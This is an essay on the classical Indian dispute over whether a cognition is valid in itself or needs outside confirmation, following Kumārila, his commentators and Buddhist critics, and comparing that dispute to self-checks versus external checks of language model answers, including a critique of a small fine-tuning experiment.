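# Self-certified and externally checked belief: an Indian dispute about knowledge and the self-verification of AI models

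## The question of whether a belief needs outside confirmation

From about the seventh century, philosophers in India argued over whether a person may rely on a belief as soon as it arises or must wait until something else confirms it. Kumārila Bhaṭṭa gave the question the form that later writers kept. He belonged to the Mīmāṃsā school, which was devoted to interpreting the Vedas, the oldest Hindu scriptures. Łucyszyna (2021), in *Sāṃkhya on the Validity (prāmāṇya) and Invalidity (aprāmāṇya) of Cognition*, counts the dispute among the liveliest in Indian epistemology, and almost every tradition joined it, including Buddhists and Jains. Users of AI language models face a similar question. They can act on a model's answer without checking it, have the model check its own work, or wait for a test that does not depend on the model.

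Suppose someone walking on a beach sees a shell glinting in the sand, takes it for a piece of silver and bends to pick it up. Mother-of-pearl mistaken for silver is a stock example of error in Indian philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kumārila*. All sides in the dispute accepted that the walker's belief was false, but they disagreed about whether the walker was entitled to it before picking up the shell, or whether it had no standing until touch or a jeweller had confirmed it. The same question arises when the glint really is silver, because the two experiences may feel exactly alike.

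### The classical terms

The Sanskrit authors wrote about cognitions (jñāna), which are single events of being aware that something is so and may be true or false. Older translations often translate jñāna as "knowledge", which is misleading because nobody can know what is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology in Classical Indian Philosophy* criticises this practice but partly excuses it, because most Indian authors regarded cognition as normally true and error as a departure from the norm.

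A source of knowledge (pramāṇa) is a process that, by definition, yields only true cognitions. The main candidates are perception, inference and testimony. The walker who took the shell for silver therefore had a "pseudo-perception", which seemed like perception but was not. The walker cannot settle an argument about the shell by saying "I saw it", because the argument is about whether the walker saw silver or only seemed to.

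Validity (prāmāṇya, literally "pramāṇa-ness") is what entitles a cognition to be relied on. Scholars disagree over whether the word means truth or something closer to justification. Łucyszyna prefers "validity" to "truth" because the Sanskrit term usually covers certainty and novelty as well as agreement with the object. Kumārila's own commentators also disagreed about its meaning. McCrea (2018), in *Justification, Credibility and Truth*, shows that Umbeka (about 700) and Pārthasārathimiśra (about 1050) both identified validity with a cognition's correspondence to its object. Sucaritamiśra, who wrote between them, identified it with the cognition's power to make a person conclude that things are so. If validity means truth, the walker's cognition only appeared to have it, whereas on Sucaritamiśra's reading the cognition had validity until the shell turned over. The encyclopedia's article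 on Kumārila, however, places Pārthasārathimiśra on the side of justification, so scholars still disagree about his view.

Intrinsic validity (svataḥ prāmāṇya), one of the two main positions, is the view that a cognition gets its validity from itself, without confirmation. The other, extrinsic validity (parataḥ prāmāṇya), is the view that validity comes from, or becomes known through, something other than the cognition.

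### What makes a cognition valid, and how anyone knows that it is

That "or" joins two questions that people easily confuse. The question of origin is what has to be in place for a cognition to be valid, and the question of ascertainment is how anyone finds out that it is. In an examination, for example, each answer is right or wrong before the examiner marks it, and marking changes only what people know about it.

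Łucyszyna illustrates both with a traveller who sees a lake in a forest. On the question of origin, a believer in intrinsic validity holds that the ordinary causes of seeing (eyes, an object, contact between them) are enough to produce a valid cognition. Only a defect, such as an eye disease or too great a distance, makes the cognition invalid. A believer in extrinsic validity holds that a valid cognition also requires good qualities (healthy eyes, a steady mind, a suitable distance).

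These may be two descriptions of the same facts, since healthy eyes just are eyes without disease. Medieval philosophers saw this too. *The Sarva-Darsana-Samgraha*, which Cowell translated in 1882, includes a debate in which a critic of Mīmāṃsā argues that right cognition appears when defects are absent and fails to appear when they are present, so the absence of defects must be an additional cause of it. The Mīmāṃsā reply is that this absence only prevents wrong cognition. The disagreement seems to be over what counts as a cause, and it would be hard to settle by looking at eyes or lakes.

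Ascertainment affects what people do. The traveller who accepts intrinsic validity takes the lake to be there until an overriding cognition, meaning a later one that contradicts the first (a glade comes into view) or exposes a fault in its cause. The traveller who accepts extrinsic validity withholds acceptance until there is further evidence, such as a drink or a swim. Kumārila's best-known argument, that a demand for confirmation leads to an endless series of confirmations, applies only to ascertainment. As Pārthasārathimiśra pointed out, good eyesight can be among the causes of a true cognition without starting an endless series. The series begins only when somebody has to know that the eyesight was good.

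A person could consistently answer the two questions differently, holding that ordinary causes are enough for a belief to be true but that only a check can show that it is. The Indian schools mostly gave the same answer to both, which helps explain why the questions are easily confused.

### The traditional map of the schools

Validity and invalidity can each be intrinsic or extrinsic, which makes four combinations. Kumārila listed all four and argued for one of them. Some seven centuries later, in a survey of Indian systems called the *Sarvadarśanasaṃgraha*, Mādhava assigned a school to each in a short verse that textbooks have relied on since. The schools included Nyāya, which specialised in logic and debate, and Sāṃkhya, an old system that divided reality into matter and consciousness.

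| School, according to Mādhava | Validity | Invalidity | The glimpse of "silver" on this view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sāṃkhya | intrinsic | intrinsic | Its truth or falsity belongs to it from the start and is evident without outside help |
| Nyāya | extrinsic | extrinsic | Something else has to settle the matter either way |
| Buddhists | extrinsic | intrinsic | It counts as unreliable until something confirms it |
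| Mīmāṃsā | intrinsic | extrinsic | It counts as valid until something overturns it |

The verse is a convenient summary of the positions, but it is unreliable about who held them. Łucyszyna examined the surviving Sāṃkhya texts down to the fifteenth century and found that none of them contained the view in Mādhava's top row. What evidence they contain points to the Mīmāṃsā combination, which Aniruddha, a fifteenth-century Sāṃkhya commentator, adopted outright. The view in the top row is also odd, since a single cognition can hardly present itself as both valid and invalid.

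The Buddhist row is no more reliable. Mīmāṃsā authors did have a recognisable Buddhist opponent in mind, who held that seeing a jar establishes little until one has carried water in it. But Łucyszyna notes that several modern scholars find no support in Buddhist texts for the view in the verse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Indian epistemology even groups the Yogācāra Buddhists, an idealist school, with Mīmāṃsā and most of Vedānta, as holding that knowledge is inherently known to be true.

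Nyāya is also closer to Mīmāṃsā than the table suggests. The same article describes a Nyāya thinker as someone who trusts cognitions without checking them unless there is reason to, and then checks by identifying the source or seeing whether action succeeds. The two schools still disagree about the status of a belief that nobody has challenged. Mīmāṃsā holds that a person with such a belief already has all the certification there is. Nyāya holds that the person may act on the belief, and perhaps knows the thing in question, but needs a further cognition directed at the first to know that they know it.

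Dasgupta (1922), in *A History of Indian Philosophy Volume 1*, illustrates the remaining difference with a mirage. For Nyāya, travellers who walk towards water and find sand show that the original perception could not establish its own truth. For Mīmāṃsā, the fact that people set off at once, without hesitation, shows that the cognition carried conviction from the start. Both observations are accurate, and they are compatible because people can be convinced by a perception that later proves false.

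### Why the schools cared

Mīmāṃsā had a practical interest in whether beliefs need outside confirmation, because its scriptures contain injunctions such as the one telling whoever desires heaven to perform a certain sacrifice. Perception and inference, the usual means of confirmation, cannot show that a sacrificer reaches heaven. The belief that this injunction produces would therefore never count as knowledge if every cognition needed outside confirmation. It counts at once if a cognition stands until something overturns it, since nobody can observe that the sacrifice failed either.

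This gave the school a reason to defend default acceptance for cognitions of every kind. Its opponents did not grant that the Vedas were a source of knowledge, so a principle restricted to recognised sources would have assumed what Mīmāṃsā needed to show. Even the general principle shows only that a believer in the Vedas is reasonable. To claim unique authority for the Vedas, the school added that they have no author, so nobody could have lied or been mistaken in composing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Kumārila stresses that the general theory of knowledge is logically independent of this addition. The American philosopher William Alston later built a very similar theory to defend belief in God, whereas Kumārila argued against theism.

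A reader can therefore set the authorless Vedas aside and still evaluate the theory. But the scriptural case does expose a weakness, because a rule of believing a claim until evidence overturns it is most permissive with claims that no evidence could ever overturn.

### The question put to a language model

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Developers train it on a very large body of writing by having it predict each next token and adjusting its internal numbers to give the actual next token a higher probability. To answer a question, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

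Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.80 and "Sydney" 0.15, with the rest spread over other tokens (the figures are invented). A setting called temperature controls how the software chooses among them. At zero, it always picks the most probable token, here "Canberra". At one, it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about one run in seven produces "Sydney". The sentence is equally fluent either way, so, as with the two glances on the beach, a reader cannot tell from the look of the answer whether it is right.

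A language model's probability for a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. Three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. This is the probability of that exact wording, which differs from the probability that the answer is true because dozens of wordings of the same true answer can split the probability among them. Researchers have several ways to turn such numbers into a usable measure of confidence.

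The classical terms apply fairly directly to AI models. The model's answer corresponds to the cognition, and a user who acts on it without checking practises default acceptance. Confirmation can come from a self-check, in which the same model judges its answer with no new information, or from an outside check, whose result depends on something other than a model's judgment. Asking the model whether it is sure about Canberra is a self-check, while looking in an atlas is an outside check. Running a model's program against tests is also an outside check, even if the model starts the run, because the result depends on what the program does.

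The comparison with language models is limited because Kumārila and his critics asked what a conscious subject is entitled to believe, given how things appear to that subject. Kumārila's account of how a cognition is overruled also depends on appearances, since a later cognition overrides an earlier one only if it seems to the subject to do so. The comparison does not require that anything appears to a language model. Users can measure how often a model's answers are right. Its accuracy may be excellent for school arithmetic and very poor for obscure biographies, so a single default need not suit both. The classical authors had no such figures, and an argument about entitlement does not provide them.

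It is also unclear which kind of cognition a model's answer resembles. Mīmāṃsā extended intrinsic validity to every kind except memory, which, as Dasgupta explains, depends on earlier experience and the traces it left. A model that answers a factual question without looking anything up relies on what training left in its parameters, which is closer to remembering than to seeing. For the reader, the answer works more like testimony, and Mīmāṃsā accepted that a human speaker's faults can overturn what they say. So even a strict follower of Kumārila would have grounds for treating a model's unaided recall differently from the sight of a lake.

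### An attempt to train models on Nyāya reasoning

One recent experiment brings the Indian material and language models together directly. Sathish (2026), in *Pramana*, fine-tuned two small open models, meaning that Sathish trained existing models further on a narrow set of examples. The examples were logic puzzles, such as working out who owns which pet, with solutions in six steps adapted from Nyāya:

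1. identify the doubt
2. list the sources of evidence
3. argue in a five-part syllogism
4. test the conclusion by assuming its opposite
5. look for fallacies
6. state the result as knowledge or as a hypothesis that still needs verification

Steps four and five are self-checks, since the model carries them out on its own reasoning.

Sathish trained a model with 3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on 20 examples, and one with 8 billion on 55. Sathish then gave each model ten test problems and checked whether the output followed the format and whether the final answer was right. Each model followed the format on 4 problems. The smaller model got 5 answers right, and the larger got all 10.

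The perfect score is weak evidence for the Nyāya steps. Besides being larger, the model with that score differed from the smaller one in its number of examples and started from a model already trained in step-by-step reasoning. When Sathish compared each model with its own untuned version, the larger one scored 40% both before and after tuning, while the smaller rose from 0 to 20%. That comparison is also poor, because it cut outputs off at 256 tokens when complete solutions averaged about 3,200. A breakdown by type of puzzle adds up to 4 right answers out of 10, which does not match the headline figure.

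Sathish planned to have a stronger model grade the solutions, including whether the stated confidence was appropriate, but did not run that grading on the test problems. The project also includes a link to Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical constraints can all hold together. Z3 would have been a fully external check, but Sathish left it out of the reported evaluation. The experiment therefore does not compare answers accepted without this check with answers that passed it first.

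## The argument for accepting a cognition by default

Kumārila argued that people who refuse to accept any cognition until something has confirmed it will never be able to accept one at all. He made the argument in the chapter on Vedic injunctions (codanā) of the *Ślokavārttika* ("Critical Commentary in Verse"), and scholars refer to its steps by verse number. It covers only cognitions in which something definitely seems to be so. Keating explains in *Kumārila Bhaṭṭa and Pārthasārathi Miśra on First- and Higher-Order Knowing* that a doubt, such as wondering whether a distant shape is a person or a post, has no validity to begin with.

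### Why confirmation would never end

In verse 47 Kumārila claims that every source of knowledge is intrinsically valid. His reason is that nothing can give a thing a capacity it lacks. This looks false as a general law, since stroking a steel needle with a magnet gives it the power to attract iron. The argument may also prove too much. In *The Tattvasangraha* (translated by Jha, 1937), the eighth-century Buddhist Śāntarakṣita replied that the same reasoning would make invalidity intrinsic too.

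The premise is more plausible as a claim about evidence. Suppose that glimpsing something silvery gave the walker on the beach no reason to believe that silver was there. If a jeweller then tested the object and said it was silver, the jeweller's verdict would give the walker a reason to believe it, but the glimpse still would not. An opponent could answer that a long record of correct glimpses might make a new glimpse count as evidence. But the walker knows about the record only through further cognitions, and someone who demands confirmation of the glimpse has to demand it for these as well.

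The regress begins here. If the walker may not rely on the glimpse until a jeweller confirms it, the same rule applies to hearing the jeweller's verdict, which is another cognition. The walker would need evidence that the jeweller is competent. Reading the jeweller's name in a guild register is one more cognition, and somebody would have to vouch for the register. The walker would never be permitted to believe anything. Kumārila's commentators liked to say that the whole world would be blind. In *Tattva Sangraha Vol 2*, Śāntarakṣita's commentator Kamalaśīla reports the Mīmāṃsā complaint that settling the validity of a single cognition would take a person's entire life.

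The opponent can stop the series by trusting one of these cognitions without confirmation. Kumārila then asks why the glimpse does not deserve the same trust. His Buddhist opponent answers that the experience of successful action is special, but Kumārila regards that experience as just another cognition.

The regress shows that anyone who knows anything must accept at least one cognition unconfirmed, but not that every cognition deserves such acceptance, because an opponent might still find a class of cognitions that is better than the rest. Kumārila's question puts the burden on the opponent to say what makes that class better. The argument also assumes that people do know things. A thoroughgoing sceptic could accept every step and conclude that nobody knows anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Kumārila, he made this assumption deliberately, taking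 it as plain fact that people know a great deal and asking what must be true for that to be possible.

His school also argued from action. Das (2022), in *Knowledge and Independent Checks in Mīmāṃsā*, reconstructs its case against what Das calls the Independent Check Thesis, which holds that people can rationally believe they know something only if they have independent evidence that their belief is true or reliable. Das argues that this thesis is in tension with a plausible principle connecting knowledge and action. As Bandurin (2025) summarises it in *Pārthasārathi Contra Sucarita*, the principle is that people can rationally act on an appearance only if they already treat it as knowledge. A traveller who walks to a lake to find out whether it is there would then be relying on the very belief the walk was supposed to confirm.

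Sucaritamiśra extended the Mīmāṃsā point about acting without hesitation to mistakes. Someone who mistakes a shell for silver goes after it as eagerly as someone who has found real silver, which he thought a person in doubt could not do. This argument is weaker than the regress argument, because people often act on beliefs they doubt. A thirsty traveller who thinks there is an even chance that a lake is a mirage may still have good reason to walk towards it.

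### What removes validity

According to verse 53, a cognition is valid simply because it is a cognition, and it stays valid until another cognition overrides it. The later cognition may contradict the first, as when the walker turns the "silver" over and sees the back of a shell, or it may reveal a fault in the first one's cause, as in Keating's example of someone who realises they have forgotten their glasses.

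Discovering a fault counts against a cognition less directly than a contradiction does. Pārthasārathimiśra (Pārthasārathi for short) imagined a person who sees a shell as yellow and then learns that they have an eye disease. The person still has to work out that the yellow comes from the disease and not the shell, which takes a moment longer than seeing that something is not silver. Kumārila held that the discovery contradicts the earlier cognition by implication. But the shell may really be yellow even if the person's eyes are diseased. Learning about the disease removes their reason for believing that the shell is yellow without showing that it is any other colour. This is some evidence that the validity in verse 53 is closer to justification than to truth.

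Either kind of discovery can happen without a search. Kumārila remarked that overriding cognitions usually arise without effort, so a person need not rule out every possible error before believing something. In verse 60 he added that people who are unaware of any defect should not suspect one, since they have no evidence for it.

Umbeka, the earliest of the three commentators whose work on this passage survives, considered the objection that perhaps a careful person should suspect all definite cognitions, since some that seemed definite have turned out to be false. He replied that a reasonable person does not doubt a definite cognition merely because others have gone wrong. His reply is persuasive if mistakes are rare and scattered, but it less clearly applies to someone who knows how often cognitions of a particular kind fail.

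### The rule of three or four cognitions

An overriding cognition is a cognition like any other, so something can override it in turn. Kumārila says in verses 59 to 61 that when this happens the original cognition is valid again. Suppose that the walker's morning on the beach goes on for longer than in the usual version of the story:

| What the walker becomes aware of | Standing of "that is silver" |
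|---|---|
| Something in the sand glints like silver | Valid |
| The object in the walker's hand has the rough back of a shell | Not valid |
| The walker picked up the wrong object, and the one that glinted is still in the sand | Valid again |
| The object that glinted has the rough back of a shell too | Not valid |

When the walker notices the mix-up, they find a fault in how they came to believe it was a shell, which removes the objection to "that is silver." They learn nothing new about what glinted. According to Kumārila, the original cognition was intrinsically valid all along, so it needed no support either at first or after the objection was removed.

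Kumārila then says that after three or four cognitions nobody seeks another, because by then one side or the other will have intrinsic validity. McCrea argues that this is only a rule of thumb, so the fourth cognition need not be final. The walker, for example, might go on to discover a silver coin stuck inside the shell. Kumārila also insists that later cognitions have the same status as the first, and in verses 75 and 76 he attacks the idea that a confirming cognition has any extra validity. A fourth cognition is therefore still open to correction.

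By the same reasoning, in McCrea's account, a belief that survives several rounds of scrutiny has exactly the kind and degree of justification it had at the start. Keating makes a similar point about agreement. On Kumārila's view, a cognition is either valid or not, and matching cognitions cannot make it more valid. This is the least intuitive part of the theory, because most people would feel surer of the silver after a jeweller, a chemist and a bank had all accepted it, but Kumārila can say only that nothing has overturned their belief.

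### What the three commentators made of the silver

The standing of the walker's mistaken belief before the shell turns over depends on what validity is. Pārthasārathi organised the disagreement among the commentators around three questions:

- Does validity come from the cognition itself or from the cognition's own causes?
- Does validity really arise in this way, or does it only appear to?
- Is validity a matter of matching the object, or of convincing a person that the object is so?

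| Commentator | What validity is | Why it is intrinsic | "That is silver" before the shell turns over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbeka | Agreement with the object | The cognition's own causes produce it, without any added good quality | Invalid from the start |
| Pārthasārathi | Agreement with the object | The cognition itself makes it appear | Invalid from the start, but it appears valid |
| Sucarita | The power to produce conviction | The cognition itself produces it | Valid |

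Umbeka separated validity from conviction altogether. He said that smoke has validity in relation to fire, even if it makes nobody aware of anything, because it does not occur without fire. The glimpse of silver convinces the walker but has no validity, because there is no silver.

Pārthasārathi objected that verse 53 would then make no sense. If validity is truth and really arises with the cognition, it cannot disappear later, since the walker's belief did not change from true to false when the shell turned over. Only the appearance of truth disappeared, so Pārthasārathi concluded that Kumārila must have been talking about this appearance.

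Sucarita avoided the problem by dropping truth from the definition. On his account, the walker's cognition really has validity at first and later loses it.

Pārthasārathi attacked this view as well. In most of his criticism he assumed that the conviction must be accurate, which Sucarita did not require. He offered only a short argument against the view Sucarita actually held. He argued that a later cognition does not destroy a conviction, because the conviction perishes on its own. McCrea finds this unconvincing because all cognitions are momentary, so the same argument would prevent a later cognition from removing the appearance of validity on which Pārthasārathi's own account depends. Bandurin disputes McCrea's translation and reads Pārthasārathi as speaking only of false convictions, which are bound to perish once they meet contrary evidence. This reading makes the argument more sensible,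 but the argument still relies on a notion of falsity that Sucarita's definition of validity leaves out.

Sources disagree about when Sucarita lived. McCrea dates him before Pārthasārathi, but the encyclopedia's article on Kumārila dates Sucarita to about 1120 and Pārthasārathi to about 1075. Łucyszyna prefers the tenth century and gives a good reason: two Buddhist philosophers active in the first half of the eleventh century mention the author of Sucarita's commentary. The earlier date also makes it easier to see how Pārthasārathi could have criticised him.

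Despite their differences, the three commentators all held that a reasonable person accepts a definite cognition until there is a specific reason not to. All three would therefore let the walker bend down for the silver.

### The modern dispute over what Kumārila meant

Modern scholars disagree about which commentator understood Kumārila best. John Taber, in a 1992 article, and Dan Arnold, in works from 2001 and 2005, favoured Pārthasārathi. They read him as saying that every definite cognition, true or false, gives a person justification. Taber added that if nothing overturns the cognition in the long run, the person may suppose that it is true.

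Taber and Arnold objected that Umbeka's theory reintroduces extrinsic validity. If sound causes make a cognition valid, they argued, a person has to inspect those causes to find out whether it is valid. McCrea replies that Umbeka explicitly rejected any such inspection in his comments on verses 53 and 60. This reply seems right, and it puts Umbeka much closer to Pārthasārathi than Taber and Arnold supposed.

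McCrea prefers Sucarita's interpretation, mainly because of Kumārila's wording. Kumārila uses a single pair of terms, valid and invalid, and says that cognitions have validity and sometimes lose it. Sucarita can take every verse as written, while Umbeka and Pārthasārathi both have to suppose that Kumārila sometimes means real validity and sometimes only the appearance of it.

This simplicity has a drawback. McCrea says that, on Sucarita's reading, people can only sort cognitions into those that are currently falsified and those that are not, and cannot even think of themselves as getting gradually closer to the truth. McCrea accepts this and compares it with the view of Thomas Kuhn, a twentieth-century historian of science, that science can progress without moving towards a final true account. Keating doubts that Kumārila would have agreed, since he "surely has a realist, broadly correspondence-based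 account of truth".

Kumārila's view that perception yields only true cognitions supports Keating's doubt. On this view the walker never perceived silver, so it is hard to see how the glimpse could have had the validity of perception. The verses on losing and regaining validity favour Sucarita, but this view of perception favours the other two. Keating notes that the scholar Kei Kataoka thinks no consistent reading is possible.

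Bandurin, who defends Pārthasārathi, raises a problem for Sucarita. A psychiatric patient is convinced that he is Napoleon, and nothing his doctors say weakens his conviction. If validity is just the power to convince, his belief is valid. Sucarita could say that it is valid for the patient and invalid for the doctors, but Bandurin answers that the doctors are then in no better position than the patient, since both are simply convinced. Pārthasārathi can add that the doctors are right and the patient is wrong.

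Taber and Arnold disagree less with McCrea when they discuss Pārthasārathi. Keating describes this disagreement as being over whether every cognition really has warrant, which is roughly justification, or whether every cognition appears to be true. On either claim, the walker is entitled to believe there is silver until something defeats that belief, but the entitlement doesn't guarantee that there is any silver.

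### Whether overriding cognitions get special treatment

Kumārila's rule seems to favour whichever cognition comes later. When a walker glimpses silver and then sees a shell instead, the second cognition cancels the first at once and without any confirmation, but the walker might just as well suspect the second.

The encyclopedia replies on Kumārila's behalf that whether one cognition overrides another depends on how things seem to the person, not on which cognition is newer. When the walker turns the object over, he or she experiences this as finding out that it was not silver. Kumārila says in verse 57 that a contradicting cognition is partly about the falsity of the earlier one. The walker's glimpse of silver had no such content, because there was nothing yet for it to correct. If the light is poor and the rough surface might be mud on a coin, the walker does not have this experience of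 correction and is left in doubt, with two possibilities and nothing to decide between them.

This answers the charge of favouritism, since an overriding cognition gets no more trust than the original did and remains open to correction. But it makes correction depend on how strongly the contrary evidence strikes a person, which may have little to do with how good the evidence is. An obstinate walker could look at the back of the shell, feel no need to revise anything, and still have a valid belief that it is silver. The patient who thinks he is Napoleon does much the same. Someone who accepts Pārthasārathi's account can at least say that the walker and the patient are mistaken, although the account gives those two no way to find this out.

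### Whether endless revision leaves any knowledge

If any cognition can be overturned at any time, perhaps nobody is ever entitled to claim knowledge. In *Slokavartika a Study*, Dixit (1983) similarly objects that a cognition nobody has proved invalid may still be invalid. This objection refutes the view that every unchallenged cognition is valid if "valid" means true, but not if it means justified, because a justified belief can be false.

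Mīmāṃsā philosophers answer the worry about endless revision by appealing to common sense. They hold that doubt needs a specific ground, and that the mere possibility of error is not one. Sucarita warned that doubting without such a ground would mean "annihilating all worldly discourse". This shows how much we would lose by demanding certainty, but it gives a sceptic who accepts that loss no reason to give way.

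A better reply separates knowing something from knowing that one knows it. Suppose a woman sees her cat on the couch and then wonders whether her belief amounts to knowledge. Immerman holds in *Kumārila and knows-knows* that, on Kumārila's view, seeing the cat already puts her in a position to know that she knows, without having her eyes tested.

Keating disagrees, because Kumārila denied that a cognition can have itself as its object. When the woman sees the cat, she is aware of the cat and not of her seeing. To become aware of her own cognition, she needs postulation (arthāpatti), reasoning in which one accepts whatever is needed to explain a fact. She remembers the cat, and she could not remember it unless she had seen it, so she must have seen it. Keating suggests that a similar argument could show that her cognition was knowledge. She might reason that if the cat had not been there,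 something would have contradicted her belief by now.

Keating also seems to disagree with Das on this point. On Keating's reading, Pārthasārathi would agree that people need an independent check before they can know that they know, whereas Das says the school rejects the demand for independent evidence. Keating and Das agree that the woman needs no check to know that her cat is on the couch.

If Keating is right, the possibility of future revision threatens mainly the believer's claim to know that she knows. She can know today that the cat is on the couch if it really is there, even though she might come across misleading evidence tomorrow. This reply requires the belief to be true, so Umbeka and Pārthasārathi can use it but Sucarita cannot. For him, the belief has nothing in its favour except that it convinces her and nothing has yet overturned it.

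## The argument for outside confirmation

People sometimes seem to see a jar when there is none, and Kumārila's opponents thought this was a reason not to accept cognitions as true by default. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Kumārila translates, Pārthasārathi has a Buddhist argue that the same experience occurs with and without a jar, so the experience alone cannot establish that there is one. On this view, only successful action (arthakriyā) can do that, which means getting the result one would expect if the cognition were true, such as being able to carry water in the jar.

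The passage draws on Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist contemporary of Kumārila, who held that a thing is real only if it can have effects. Dharmakīrti wrote almost nothing about how people ascertain validity. In *Early Tibetan Ideas on the Ascertainment of Validity*, Steinkellner finds only two brief remarks on the subject in Dharmakīrti's works. One says that people know a cognition's nature from the cognition itself, and the other that they know its validity through practice. Śāntarakṣita and his commentator Kamalaśīla gave the detailed reply to Kumārila in the eighth century.

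### Whether success needs confirming too

Kumārila counted the experience of carrying water as one more cognition, open to the same regress, but he still thought it relevant. If someone could not carry water in what had looked like a jar, the failure would override the belief that it was one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he denied only that success gives a belief a new kind of support.

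Kumārila had asked why a glimpse does not deserve the same trust as success, and Śāntarakṣita and Kamalaśīla offered several reasons. One, according to the commentary in the *Tattvasangraha*, is that sane people ask whether a cognition is valid because they want to act on it, not because they enjoy investigating. A cook who looks for fire wants a hot meal. Once the food is ready, the cook wants nothing more from the fire and has no reason to look for another confirmation. This convincingly explains why people stop checking, but it does less to show that they are right to stop, since someone who is content with a glimpse also stops.

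Another reason depends on what fire is. A person may mistake a cluster of red aśoka blossoms for fire, but will not then find the blossoms burning or cooking anything. Śāntarakṣita argues in *Tattva Sangraha Vol 2* that if the blossoms did burn and cook, they would be fire, because fire is whatever can burn and cook. But the observer has only a cognition of burning and cooking, and Kumārila's question was about that cognition.

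Kamalaśīla tried to close this gap by arguing that a cognition is aware of itself and cannot be mistaken about itself, so nobody needs a further cognition to know that the experience of success has occurred. Also in *Tattva Sangraha Vol 2*, he compared a valid cognition to a seed. A seed is what causes a sprout, and nobody demands that the sprout also be a seed. Likewise, a valid cognition is one that leads to the experience of success, and it makes no sense to ask whether that experience is valid by the same definition. This does stop the regress, but only because of how Kamalaśīla defines validity. Self-awareness guarantees that a thirsty person seems to be drinking, but not that there is any water.

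Mīmāṃsā philosophers made this point with dreams. A dreamer can see water, drink it and enjoy it, although there is no water. Kamalaśīla's replies, in Jha's translation, depend partly on which Buddhist is answering:

- A Buddhist who believes in external objects can say that validity is agreement with real things, and that the experience of success does not define it. Everyone agrees that dreams have no such objects, so a dreamed drink proves nothing.
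- Success in a dream is also fleeting and confused, while success in waking life is neither.
- A Buddhist idealist can say that the definition of validity was meant for practical life, in which people treat only waking activities as real.

The appeal to real things gives the right result for the dream, but a dreamer could apply it only after realising they had been dreaming. The contrast between confused and steady experience is more useful because a person can notice it, although some dreams are vivid. The idealist's answer relies on what people ordinarily take to be real, which brings it close to Kumārila's trust in appearances.

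Jayanta, a Nyāya philosopher of about the ninth century, faced the same objection. According to Shah's *Indian Logic Part 02*, he replied that people who are awake realise beyond doubt that they are awake. But this realisation is itself a cognition they accept without confirmation, and a dreamer may have one just like it.

Kumārila asks why one cognition deserves more trust than another. Śāntarakṣita's best answer is in a verse about error, which says in Jha's translation that the experience of success has no causes of misapprehension, whereas the original cognition may have some. "No causes" is too strong, because people can also experience success in dreams. But someone pouring water from a jar clearly has fewer ways to be wrong than someone who glimpsed the jar across a room. This weaker claim is enough to answer Kumārila, although it makes the difference a matter of degree.

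### Familiar and unfamiliar cognitions

Śāntarakṣita thought that some cognitions need no confirmation. In one verse, he wrote that Mīmāṃsā has a fixed rule that validity is always intrinsic, while others hold that some cognitions are valid by themselves and some through something else. Kamalaśīla identified these others as the Buddhists and listed examples. The reasons in the table come from his comments on this verse and later ones.

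| Kind of cognition | Does it need confirmation? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A cognition's awareness of itself | No | It cannot be mistaken about itself |
| The perception of an advanced meditator | No | Repeated experience has removed the grounds for suspicion |
| The experience of successful action | No | Nothing is present that would cause an error, and the person has what they wanted |
| Inference | No | It starts from a sign that the person already knows to be inseparable from the thing inferred |
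| Trained perception | No | Repeated experience has removed the grounds for suspicion |
| Perception that might still be mistaken | Yes | The person has neither repeated experience nor a successful action to go on |
| A belief produced by the Vedas | Yes | Nobody has established that what the Vedas assert is always so |

Steinkellner counts seven kinds, while Jha's English translation combines the first two. The list contradicts the verse in which Mādhava says the Buddhists hold that validity is always extrinsic. One later Buddhist, Śaṅkaranandana, apparently did hold that view, since Tibetan commentators all attribute it to him.

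An opponent objected that philosophers could not disagree about inference if its validity were evident. Kamalaśīla answered that they disagree before the inference takes place, because they have not yet understood what makes something a reliable sign. Once a person knows that smoke comes only from fire and sees smoke, there is nothing left to confirm. This is reasonable, but it means the person already did the checking when learning how smoke and fire are connected.

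Kamalaśīla's examples of familiar perception include experts in gems and coins. A novice looking at a coin has grounds for suspicion, since a counterfeit may look the same. After enough repetition, in Jha's translation, the perception is clear and distinct from the start, and no ground for suspecting it remains. It immediately produces a judgment that classes the coin with others of its kind and separates it from everything else. An expert can therefore be certain that a coin is genuine before trying to spend it.

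What has to be repeated is less clear. A dealer who handled coins for years without finding out which ones were false would gain confidence but little skill. Kamalaśīla seems to have recognised this, because he says in the *Tattvasangraha* that people who lack repetition do not know what effective action a cognition leads to. On this reading, familiarity comes from seeing something many times and learning the outcomes. Experts can then judge at a glance without confirmation because their earlier judgements were confirmed.

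Some of Kamalaśīla's contemporaries went further and said that the expert infers validity from the similarity between a new perception and earlier ones. He asked them what the similarity was:

- If it is merely that both are cognitions, false perceptions have it too.
- If it is a red appearance, fire shares that with aśoka blossoms.
- If it is having the effects of fire, the person still has to find out about those effects, and doing so by another inference starts a regress.

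His opponents could say that repetition lets people see the relevant similarity directly. He replied that repetition might just as well let them see directly that the perception is valid. He is probably right about what experts experience, since a dealer seldom reasons from one coin to the next. But if someone asked what entitled the dealer to be so sure, the answer would have to mention the earlier coins.

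Nyāya philosophers also disagreed on this point. Shida (2004), in *The Theory of Truth in the Classical Nyaya System*, compares Jayanta with Vācaspati, who wrote about a century later. Vācaspati accepted the inference that Kamalaśīla rejected. He held that people who have repeatedly confirmed cognitions of a certain kind can infer that a new one is valid before they act on it. Jayanta made no exception even for repeated cognitions, and he attributed the idea that they are intrinsically valid to "those who fancy themselves intelligent".

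Sa skya Paṇḍita, a thirteenth-century Tibetan scholar, drew up a different list of what needs confirming. According to Steinkellner, his three cases are a first perception, one had with a distracted mind, and one with grounds for error. Success, trained perception or inference can confirm any of them.

### How Nyāya checks a cognition

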